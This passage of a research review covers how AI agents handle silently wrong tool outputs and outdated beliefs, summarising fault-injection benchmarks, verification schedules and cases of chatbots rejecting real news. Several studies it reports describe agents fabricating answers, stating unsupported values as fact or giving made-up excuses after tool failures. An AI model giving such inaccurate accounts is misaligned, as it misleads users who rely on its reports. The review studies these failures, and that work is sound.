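A certificate takes little work to check because it covers only part of the data. Suppose the task is to find the most-played song in a library. A full check would read the play count of every song. The compact certificate checks only that the library contains the same songs and that the top three have the same counts. This detects when songs near the top change places, or when someone adds or deletes a song. It misses the change if the song in ninth place jumps to first, because the certificate doesn't record that song's count.

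Ren and Zhang tested this weakness on 18 tasks by moving low-ranked items to the top without changing anything the certificate recorded. The compact certificates caught none of the 18 changes. A full scan caught all of them, but averaged 27.6 data requests instead of 8.8. It still used no model calls and took far less work than solving the task again. Whether the roughly 19 extra requests are worth making depends on how often such jumps happen and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

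A certificate also relies on the tool that reads the data. If the tool had a lasting fault when the agent created the certificate, it will return the same wrong value later, and that value will match the certificate. StaleWorld doesn't test this, since its tools always report the current data correctly. It also doesn't include rate limits or network delays, which would make each check slower than it was in the simulation.

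### Choosing what to check

An agent that can't check everything must decide where checks will help most. Zou and colleagues studied this with coding agents that fix real software bugs. At each step their system checks, the agent proposes several actions and a verifier model picks one. Because the system checks proposed actions rather than tool outputs, the study provides only indirect evidence about wrong outputs.

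In a preliminary study on 500 tasks, the agent solved 75.5% without checks. Checking every fifth step, or 21% of steps, gave 75.0% at 1.39 times the cost. Checking only the final phase, or 4% of steps, gave 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. Checking every step gave 76.0% and more than doubled the cost. The differences in accuracy are small, and each result with checks comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence about which schedule solves the most tasks. But they do show that an agent can skip most checks without an obvious loss in accuracy.

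Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to score every proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. Averaged over several runs, the share of solved tasks rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, and the cost rose by 9%, not counting the small model itself. Checking more steps could also lower the success rate. On 202 of the tasks, the agent solved 72.3% when one version of the small model checked fewer than 1% of steps, but 67.2% when it checked all of them, slightly below the 68.5% solved without any checks. If most proposed actions are already good, a fallible verifier has many chances to replace a good one with a worse one.

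*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks tool returns directly. Its agent answers questions about satellite images, using tools that detect objects and measure areas. In one example, a tool meant to measure the area of small vehicles returned 507 square metres because it had included a swimming pool. The correct area was about 34 square metres. The tool had run normally and reported no error.

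RSure-Agent requires each tool to return evidence along with its result, such as the outline of the region it measured. A program first checks for missing fields and impossible values. Then the same language model that runs the agent examines the image, the evidence, and a score for how well that tool has done on similar tasks, without seeing the agent's earlier reasoning. It can accept the result, reject it, or ask for more evidence. Asking for more evidence allows up to three further calls, which all count towards a limit of ten tool calls per task.

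Checking each result as it arrived raised GPT-5's accuracy on one set of 248 questions from 64.9% to 68.1%, but used 19% more tokens and took 4% longer. Checking only the finished answer, with an existing method called CRITIC, gave 66.9% accuracy and used 64% more tokens. Checking each result as it arrives can use fewer tokens because the agent doesn't build further steps on a wrong value.

The checks still let many errors through. Across three sets of questions, among tasks with a wrong tool result, the share in which that result led to a matching wrong answer fell from 93–97% to 70–76%. An answer can also be wrong when the tool result is correct and passes the check. One question asked for the average temperature of the Sahara from June to September, but the available images stopped in August. The tool averaged them correctly, and the verifier accepted the result. The agent had noticed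 the gap, but no tool could fill it, and it chose the wrong answer. Checking the average again would not have helped, because the problem was the missing data.

### Why actions deserve more checking than answers

A wrong answer can do serious harm, but it can often be corrected before anyone relies on it, whereas a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover. This difference affects how much a check is worth. If an agent would otherwise go ahead, a perfect check is worth the probability of an error multiplied by the loss the error would cause. Suppose the copper agent is 95% sure of a price. If it is only reporting the price, and a mistake would cost $50 to fix, the check is worth $2.50. If it is placing an order, and a mistake would lose $5,000, the check is worth $250.

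A check is worth less when the agent can undo more of the loss. If the seller lets the manufacturer cancel for 200 dollars, and the true price will be known in time to cancel, a wrong order costs 200 dollars instead of 5,000 and the check is worth only 10 dollars. If a wrong order would lose more than 38,000 dollars, the agent shouldn't place it on 95% confidence without a further check.

A single success rate can hide this difference. On StaleWorld's action tasks, trusting retrieval memory had the highest success rate after a change, at 43.3%, compared with 40.6% for core certificates and 37.1% for solving afresh. But it also acted on the wrong target in 16.8% of sessions, for example by sending money or messages to the wrong person. The other two policies each did so once in 849 sessions.

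The check also has to come before the action. An agent can correct a wrong answer after sending it, but it may not be able to recover a wrong payment. A check is usually safe to repeat because it only reads data, whereas repeating a payment after a timeout may send the money twice. For this reason, when one of Ren and Zhang's agents fails partway through a stored sequence of actions, the harness gives the model a list of the completed steps and a warning not to repeat them.

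## Do language models notice silently wrong tool outputs?

An agent will only make the effort to check a tool's output if something suggests the output may be wrong. When a fault is silent, the only clue is the output itself. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models notice such faults, mostly through fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a tool's output and observe what the model does with it.

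### A broken calculator

In 2024, Sun and colleagues wrote a program that generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). They gave the model each problem with a calculator's answer that they had corrupted in one of three ways: changing a digit (25 became 21), adding or removing digits (25 became 205), or flipping the sign (25 became −25).

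The five models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, tended to copy the wrong answer, sometimes with an invented justification. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator. A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and that the model should verify its output was most helpful for models that were more likely to accept the tool's output. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

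A model that rejected every calculator answer would also do well on this test, so Sun and colleagues added 300 correct answers and asked the models only to accept or reject each answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly without the disclaimer and 95% with it. Command-R, a smaller model, scored 62% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The warnings made the two smaller models reject far more answers, including many correct ones, which explains part of their apparent gain in detecting errors.

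Step-by-step reasoning did not always help with this task. Most of the mistakes that models made while reasoning were false rejections, in which they rejected the calculator's correct answer because they had miscopied the problem and solved a different one. These cases are caller error rather than tool malfunction.

The same paper includes a harder test, with mistakes that tools made on their own. These are harder to catch than arithmetic errors, since a model can often redo a sum. The tools were the simulated household robot's object detector and its planner, which proposed the next movement. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at the robot's camera image and accepted or rejected the tool's output, in 214 cases for the detector and 490 for the planner. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of rejections that were right with the share of errors caught, ranged from 40 to 69 out of 100. With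 warnings and step-by-step reasoning, most scores were between 60 and 70. For comparison, rejecting every output would score 67 if half of them were wrong.

### Agents respond to error messages

The models in those tests were asked whether a particular output was right, but an agent in the middle of a job has to decide to check without being asked. Kraishan studied this with 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. A program between the agent and its tools injected one fault at a chosen point, and later calls worked normally.

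Three of the four faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool, or a rejected parameter name, as if the provider had renamed the parameter. The fourth, silent corruption, changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Six models ran 1,920 trials, a fifth of them without a fault. Kraishan left out 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, then read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

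| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | – |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% | 0.8 |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 2.0 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 2.0 |
| Rejected parameter name | 284 | 91.2% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the sensitivity measure d′, calculated from Kraishan's rates with the 26.8% for correct results as the false-alarm rate. For all explicit errors together, the hit rate is 91.3% and d′ is 1.36 + 0.62 = 1.98, compared with 0.84 for silent corruption.

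Agents noticed the three explicit errors at almost identical rates, even though the errors call for quite different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to change its plan when a tool is missing. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result. Timing doesn't explain the gap in detection between timeouts and silent corruption, since both occurred at the second step in the median trial.

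The d′ estimate of 0.8 is rough. The 95% confidence intervals run from 45.7% to 71.2% for silent corruption and from 17.8% to 36.5% for correct results. Combining the least favourable ends of these intervals gives a d′ of 0.2, and combining the most favourable ends gives 1.5.

The 26.8% is also an imperfect false-alarm rate. These environments produce real errors, such as failed logins. Kraishan excluded fault-free trials in which the call under study returned such an error, but an agent could still have been discussing an earlier error or a correct result that was bad for the task. If the true false-alarm rate were only 10%, d′ for silent corruption would be 1.5. The judge introduces errors too. It agreed with a human on 85.9% of 92 trials, and random mislabelling would make detection look worse than it was. Kraishan also measured the rate for correct results halfway through each run, whereas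 most silent corruption came earlier.

Taken at face value, these rates would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. If one tool output in a thousand were wrong, only about one alarm in 450 would be correct.

Counting completed tasks would have hidden most of this, because an agent can read a wrong price and repeat it to its user without altering the environment. After silent corruption, 60.4% of runs left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time, so the fault seems to have made almost no difference to the environment's final state.

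Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a similar divide with returns that were visibly useless. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never supplied them. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated, without a warning, a value the return couldn't support, or if it refused with a made-up excuse. Under a typical business prompt, none of the replies were dishonest when the return's status field was "error". When the field was "ok", the share of dishonest replies ranged from 3.5% for returns cut off before the value to 45.3% for returns with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]".

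The 45.3% overstates the danger because it includes replies that give the balance as "[REDACTED]", which would fool few people. Comparing an error with an empty result is fairer, since neither contains a value to repeat. In that comparison, dishonest replies rise from 0% with an error to 8.1% with an empty result, a much smaller increase.

### Some silent faults are easier to see than others

A negative price should be easier to catch than a price that is 9% too low. *When Tools Fail* introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark whose silent faults were meant to be obvious. The instructions for generating them required that each one be detectable through common sense or basic logic alone. Examples include a count of 10 next to an empty list, and weather for Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing.

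ToolMaze has 400 tasks that chain simulated tools together. Agents attempt each task once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. Each fault is either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. An agent recovers from a temporary fault by calling the tool again, and from a permanent one by switching to another tool or, if there isn't one, stopping and reporting the problem. The table shows average recovery rates for nine models whose instructions warned that tools might fail.

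| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 5% of temporary silent faults instead of 30%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 8% instead of 55%.

These rates understate how often models noticed something wrong, because a model can notice a fault and still fail to recover. In one of the paper's examples, a model recognised that the data were corrupt but then used another tool that it should not have called after such a failure. The prompts also told agents never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge, which may have discouraged them from overruling an absurd value. Even so, the remedy is the same in both cases, so the gap between 81% and 28% is hard to explain unless models missed many faults.

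In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault and compared each final answer with the truth. They counted an answer as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data were unavailable.

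| Agent | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |

Across 2,100 runs with faults, the worst fault was a partial result, in which the tool left out some of the data but reported success. It led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The fabrication rate was probably higher for results that really were incomplete, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the result had only one row.

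Kaynar and colleagues then kept the task, the tool and the timing the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. This is good evidence that what the tool returns affects how often agents fabricate answers, and that differences in task difficulty don't explain the effect.

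"Fabrication" is a harsh word for the revenue example, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had. It failed to notice that half the rows were missing, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". As evidence, they point out that agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs with partial or malformed data. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the faults were permanent and another call would have returned damaged data again.

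Some faults leave no sign. The simulated catalogue used by Dip and colleagues returns a single number, so if the server ignores an agent's filter, the agent sees only a plausible count. Three newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong counts in 70.2% of such runs, not much below the 74.0% for seven open models. Software that had learned rules from correct returns did no better, flagging 3.5% of the runs with faults and 6.2% of those without.

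A judge model did much better when it could also see the results of extra queries to the same catalogue, which showed that the counts didn't add up. It flagged 82.4% of runs with faults and 13.9% of those without, for a d′ of about 2.0. That matches the sensitivity to explicit errors in Kraishan's experiment. So a language model can recognise this kind of fault once it has evidence from outside the return. (Recognising a fault doesn't guarantee a better answer, since agents often pass on values they have doubted.)

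### Do more reasoning and reminders help?

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, and a similar model from the same family that replies directly. On the same tasks and faults, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two types recovered about equally well. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and smaller and less certain for Claude and DeepSeek.

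Other experiments suggest that reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs overall, and from 38% to 52% in runs with partial results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, thinking made two Qwen models less likely to adopt the subtler kind of corrupted result from each of the three tools tested.

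These findings may not conflict. Kraishan counted an agent as noticing a fault only if its message showed that it had. A reasoning model that spotted a fault and changed course without saying so would appear to notice less and act more, which is the pattern Kraishan found. The better-supported conclusion is that reasoning reduces wrong answers, but not by enough to make agents reliable.

Reminders have also had mixed results. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Across 480 trials, this made no clear difference: detection of silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

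Sun and colleagues' disclaimer had worked much better than Kraishan's instruction. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction loses its effect when a model is carrying out a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had only a single output to consider. Sun and colleagues also told models that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan only asked for a comparison with expectations. And a model may have no way to verify an account balance, whereas it can check a sum by redoing it.

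The ToolMaze results fit this last explanation. Its warning also helped during long tasks, but the faults were visible to anyone who looked, and the prompt told agents what to do about them. A reminder probably helps when a closer look is enough to expose the fault. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same reminder for faults of varying visibility.

Telling an agent what has gone wrong helps much more than telling it to be careful. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built a benchmark called ToolBench-X with 1,106 tasks. Each task contains one of five problems:

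- The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name or unit.
- Software between the agent and the tool drops or alters part of the request.
- The tool crashes or times out.
- The result arrives in an unexpected format.
- Several sources give incomplete or conflicting information.

Every task still has at least one route to the correct answer. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. On average, the models solved 58% of tasks with unexpected formats but only 26% of those with altered requests.

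Tian and colleagues then studied five models on 200 of the tasks. The models solved a larger share of the tasks with working tools than with faulty ones, by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. When a model failed with faulty tools, the researchers either told it what the problem was or gave it ten more rounds without telling it. The explanation raised the share of solved tasks by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5.

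They conclude that the main difficulty is diagnosis, and that models can usually recover once they know what is wrong. The comparison supports this, but the paper also calls the explanations "targeted recovery hints", so some may have pointed to the solution as well as the problem. Many of these problems, such as crashes, are also obvious, so the benchmark tests whether agents can work out the cause of a problem more than whether they notice one.

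### When a faulty tool is worse than no tool

An agent that recognised misleading tool outputs could ignore them and do about as well as if it had no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. Their agents searched a collection of Wikipedia pages to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, or to check claims from FEVER. The instructions and available actions stayed the same, but the search tool returned the right pages, no information, or passages that didn't match the request. A smaller experiment used a calculator and school mathematics problems.

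| Model and task | Correct returns | No information | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, the agent scored much lower with misleading returns than with no information. GPT-4o could often answer from memory, scoring 52.7, but its score lost nearly all of its value when the search tool kept returning the wrong text.

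This doesn't mean that GPT-4o accepted what it read as true. It used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have kept searching for something useful until it ran out of steps. That would be no better for the user than accepting a false statement. The calculator result is closer to the copper example. Whole-number answers were wrong by about 10%, and the calculator gave the same wrong answer each time, so repeating a calculation couldn't reveal the error.

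A single bad return did much less harm. When only Qwen's first search was misleading, it scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 44.8 when every return was correct. The main result also held when the errors were more believable. When searches returned wrong pages on related subjects, Qwen scored 9.5, less than half its score with no information.

Qwen was more likely to fail in runs where its first step contained more hedging. This is also a reason to be careful with Kraishan's detection rates, which count an expression of doubt as noticing even if the agent goes on to use the value.

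### How the tested models compare with the newest ones

None of these experiments included the strongest public models as of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest models tested are the GPT-5.6 family, used by Dip and colleagues, followed by models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ToolMaze. Kraishan's paper appeared in October 2026 but tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and older or smaller models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o and small open models, and the models in the calculator study are now mainly of historical interest.

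The exact percentages may not hold for current models, but newer models won't necessarily have solved the problem. Among six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a rate of recovery from faults only 4.9 points higher. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar numbers of correct answers, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 reused the bad value from a silent failure in 55.9% of cases, compared with an average of 42.2% for all models.

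The latest models probably catch more absurd values, since they know more and reason better. But when a server ignores a filter and returns a plausible count, nothing in the output looks wrong, so a better model has an advantage only if it decides to make another call. The small difference between GPT-5.6 and the open models in Dip and colleagues' experiment is what we would expect if neither group often made another call.

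### Almost no test includes a real surprise

These experiments include correct tool outputs for comparison, but almost none include correct outputs that are surprising. The researchers corrupt the tool and leave the simulated world unchanged, so the corruption is the only unusual event. A model that distrusted everything unexpected would therefore score well.

Suppose an agent always knows roughly what number to expect and rejects anything more than 15% away from it. It would catch every number Kraishan corrupted, since the smallest change was 20%, and accept all the ordinary results. But it would have rejected the correct New York copper price at the end of November 2026 if it had last checked a month earlier, because the price had fallen 15.43%.

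The obvious faults in ToolMaze have the same weakness. The instructions for creating them suggest a temperature of −50°C in a city, or a price of −50 dollars, as values that common sense should reject. But Yakutsk, in Siberia, gets that cold in some winters, and American crude oil futures settled at about −37 dollars a barrel on 20 April 2020. The benchmark would credit an agent that halted at such values with recovering from a permanent fault, even though halting would have been a mistake if the tool had been correctly reporting the weather or the oil price.

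Sun and colleagues came closest to measuring how often suspicion leads models to reject correct answers, because they included as many correct answers as corrupted ones. But sums have fixed answers, so a correct one could surprise a model only if the model had miscalculated. Their household-robot test used naturally occurring mistakes, and some of its correct outputs may have looked odd, but the scores don't show how models handled those outputs. Kraishan's 26.8% is a false-alarm rate for ordinary results, and the rate for true but surprising ones could be much higher.

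StaleWorld, the set of tasks with outdated memories described in the previous section, has the opposite limitation, because its data change but its tools always report them correctly. A better experiment would combine the two and show the agent the same surprising value in two versions of a task. For example, the tool could report in both versions that copper has fallen to 9,072 dollars, when the price has really fallen in only one of them. A timestamp or a second feed would give the agent a fair chance of telling the versions apart. An agent that always trusted its tools would fail half of these tasks, and so would one that always distrusted surprises.

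## When models dismiss or overlook a real change

Agents also make the opposite mistake of keeping an old belief when the world has changed and a correct report of the change is available. Sometimes the agent receives the report and rejects it, which is a false alarm. Sometimes it never checks because the old belief seems good enough. The user gets the same outdated answer in both cases, but an agent that rejects the report needs a better estimate of how likely it is to be true, while an agent that never checks needs a reason to call the tool.

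### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a military raid. Within hours the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen". Perplexity, a search service built on language models, suggested that such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

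WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour and blamed the training cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. For the version of ChatGPT it used, the cutoff was September 2024. CJR disagrees, because when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers conclude that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decided whether to search.

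An automated system, rather than the model, may decide whether to search. Chatbot companies use such systems because searching takes time and computing power. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the magazine's question had been flagged as "likely fraud", so Perplexity used less computing power on the answer and may have relied on stale data.

CJR is probably right that ChatGPT didn't search, but the cutoff matters too, because it explains why ChatGPT's belief was outdated. The evidence is thin, though. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing about WIRED's test, it no longer made the mistake, and he suspects that OpenAI had already patched the problem. A patch could explain the Tow Center's result just as well as inconsistent searching does. There was also far more news coverage to find by 5 January.

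### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3. The model's training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. In Karpathy's account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model would not accept that it was 2025. When he showed it articles, images and Wikipedia entries, it insisted that they were AI-generated fakes and pointed out the "dead giveaways". Then he noticed that he had left its search tool off. Once he switched it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

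Here the model had the evidence and rejected it. Some of its doubt was reasonable, since all the evidence came from one person who could have forged it. The search tool provided a separate source. The "dead giveaways" are harder to defend. The model found them in real pages, so they can't have been good signs of forgery. This was a single conversation, though, and Karpathy thinks he may have had an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message).

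Other users saw similar doubts with the search tool on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a February 2026 exchange in which Gemini was asked who leads the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its visible reasoning had described the search results as "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2 as fictional in its reasoning. The piece reports that Gemini used a lot of time and tokens treating the present as hypothetical but nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so a test that scored only final answers would have recorded no false alarm.

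### How a training cutoff leads to both errors

An expectation should become less certain as it ages. A fall in the price of copper from 10,000 to 9,072 dollars would be surprising overnight but unremarkable over six months, or about 126 trading days, because ordinary daily movements typically add up to about 1,700 dollars in that time. A model that treats its training data as current will therefore underestimate the probability that something has changed.

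Suppose chief executives stay in their jobs for five years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. About 9.5% will leave within six months, but only about 0.05% on any one day. A model whose training ended six months ago searches for a company's chief executive and finds a report naming someone new. Suppose the chance of finding such a report is 95% if the company has changed chief executives, and 0.1%, through a hoax or an error, if it has not. Suppose also that a wrong answer costs the user 10 dollars. The table applies Bayes' rule to these invented figures.

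| What the model assumes | Probability of a new chief executive before searching | Probability after the report | Expected loss from answering without searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed | 9.5% | 99% | 95 cents |
| One day has passed | 0.05% | 34% | Half a cent |
| Six months have passed, but false reports are 100 times as common | 9.5% | 50% | 95 cents |

A model that ignores the six months is relying on an outdated assumption, which can lead to two errors. Under that assumption, the model should conclude that the report is probably false, even though it judges the search tool's reliability correctly. If a search costs two cents, the model should also conclude that searching isn't worth the money.

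The last row shows that a model can also reject true news when its estimate of how much time has passed is accurate but its estimate of how often news is faked is too high. This may be part of Gemini's problem. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes a user, Alice Blair, who speculates that Google trained the model on so many artificial tests that it treats every situation as a likely test. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text the model will read, had this side effect. Neither has direct evidence, and an outdated estimate of the date would produce much the same behaviour.

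Giving the model the date helps only if the model accepts it and works out what follows from it. Gemini's system prompt gave Blair's model the correct date, but the model's reasoning treated it as part of a fictional scenario. The date also helps less with sudden events such as Maduro's capture, which was improbable on any particular day. The best clue in that case was the question itself, because people seldom ask about the capture of a president unless something has happened.

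### Searching without reading

Models that can search usually do so when a question requires it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a study by Kale in which four models searched for 87.5–93.9% of such questions. The paper's own experiments show failures that can occur after the search.

The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested. The facts included athletes' clubs, company revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels. In one test, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, and the prompt gave the date as 8 August. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said that Chriss had the job, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

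Search raised the models' accuracy in judging claims from 46–58%, about what they would get by guessing, to 77–98%. Luna, using OpenAI's own search tool, searched in all 1,747 trials with changed facts. But in 53.6% of them, it opened no page and answered from the snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result.

Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten search results for each fact. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. When the open-weight models relied on snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers about athletes' clubs were outdated. The snippets mentioned the current club for 72% of these athletes and the old club for 70%, so they often didn't make clear which club was current. On questions that asked for sources, the models gave 33 citations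 for outdated answers, and 27 of them led to pages that contradicted the answer.

The models decided when to open a page, so these comparisons don't prove that more reading would have prevented the errors. A smaller experiment is better evidence because the researchers varied what the model could see. They used 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claims.

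| Model | No evidence | Search results | Current page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma behaved as if it held outdated beliefs that evidence could correct. In all 14 of its failures with search results, it had not opened any of the pages. Qwen accepted only one outdated claim when it had no evidence but about a third of them after searching, so most of those errors probably came from outdated text in the search results. If so, Qwen trusted old sources too much, although its answers would look the same if it had trusted new ones too little.

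Putting the right page in the prompt did not always help either. Walters and colleagues gave three models a prompt that stated as fact that an athlete played for their old club, then included the athlete's current Wikipedia page. They measured how strongly each layer favoured the old or the new club. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club was ahead partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. Because the prompt asserted the old club, this experiment can't show whether the wrong answer came from the model's outdated memory or from the false statement in the prompt.

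### Ignoring what a tool returns

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often models fail to call a tool and how often they ignore its result. It has 750 questions that require a tool, covering finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools returned values, such as share prices, chosen to contradict what a model might remember. Soni classified each response by combining votes from a simple program and two judge models. The table shows six of the 19 models.

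| Model | Made no valid tool call | Called the tool but ignored the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% |

Every model except the smaller Llama failed to call the tool more often than it ignored the tool's result. Models ignored results most often in finance. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Both figures come from the program alone, which sometimes mistook a faithful paraphrase for an ignored result. Soni suggests that models have plausible values in memory for share prices and similar figures, and that these compete with what the tool returns.

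The benchmark's designer invented the values in the tool results and decided to count them as correct, so a model that found an unfamiliar share price suspicious might have been reasoning well. An agent could avoid ever losing a point for ignoring a result by believing all of them, and could do well in tests with corrupted tools by distrusting every surprise.

In mathematics, correctness doesn't depend on the designer's decision. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models that write and run short Python programs while solving problems. One problem asks for the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y=\tfrac{1}{2}x^2-9$, squared. If $u=x^2$, the squared distance is

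$$u+\left(\tfrac{u}{2}-9\right)^2=\tfrac{u^2}{4}-8u+81$$

This is smallest at $u=16$, where it equals 17. The program returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

A language model reviewed more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts like this. Among the wrong answers, 40–60% contained a conflict between the solving model's reasoning and the program's result. In more than half of those conflicts, the final answer followed the reasoning. Each of four models ignored a correct program result in at least 15% of its errors on each of four problem sets.

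These figures cover only wrong answers, which makes the preference look worse than it is. When a model rightly overruled a faulty program, its answer was usually correct and so wasn't counted. The figures don't show that models should always accept the program's output, and another result in the paper indicates they shouldn't.

Xu, Ji and colleagues calculated the model's confidence in each program from the probabilities it gave the tokens as it wrote them. If the confidence was above a threshold, the harness inserted an instruction to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserted an instruction to reconsider the program and the reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy dropped when the threshold was so low that the model believed every result or so high that it believed none. The method doesn't need a measure of Python's reliability because the likely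 fault is in the program the model wrote, which is caller error. The study doesn't cover search engines or other tools whose data can change.

### Experienced agents and changed tools

An outdated expectation can also come from an agent's own recent work. StaleWorld tested agents whose stored results had gone out of date. A different team's study, *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), tested agents whose way of using a tool was outdated.

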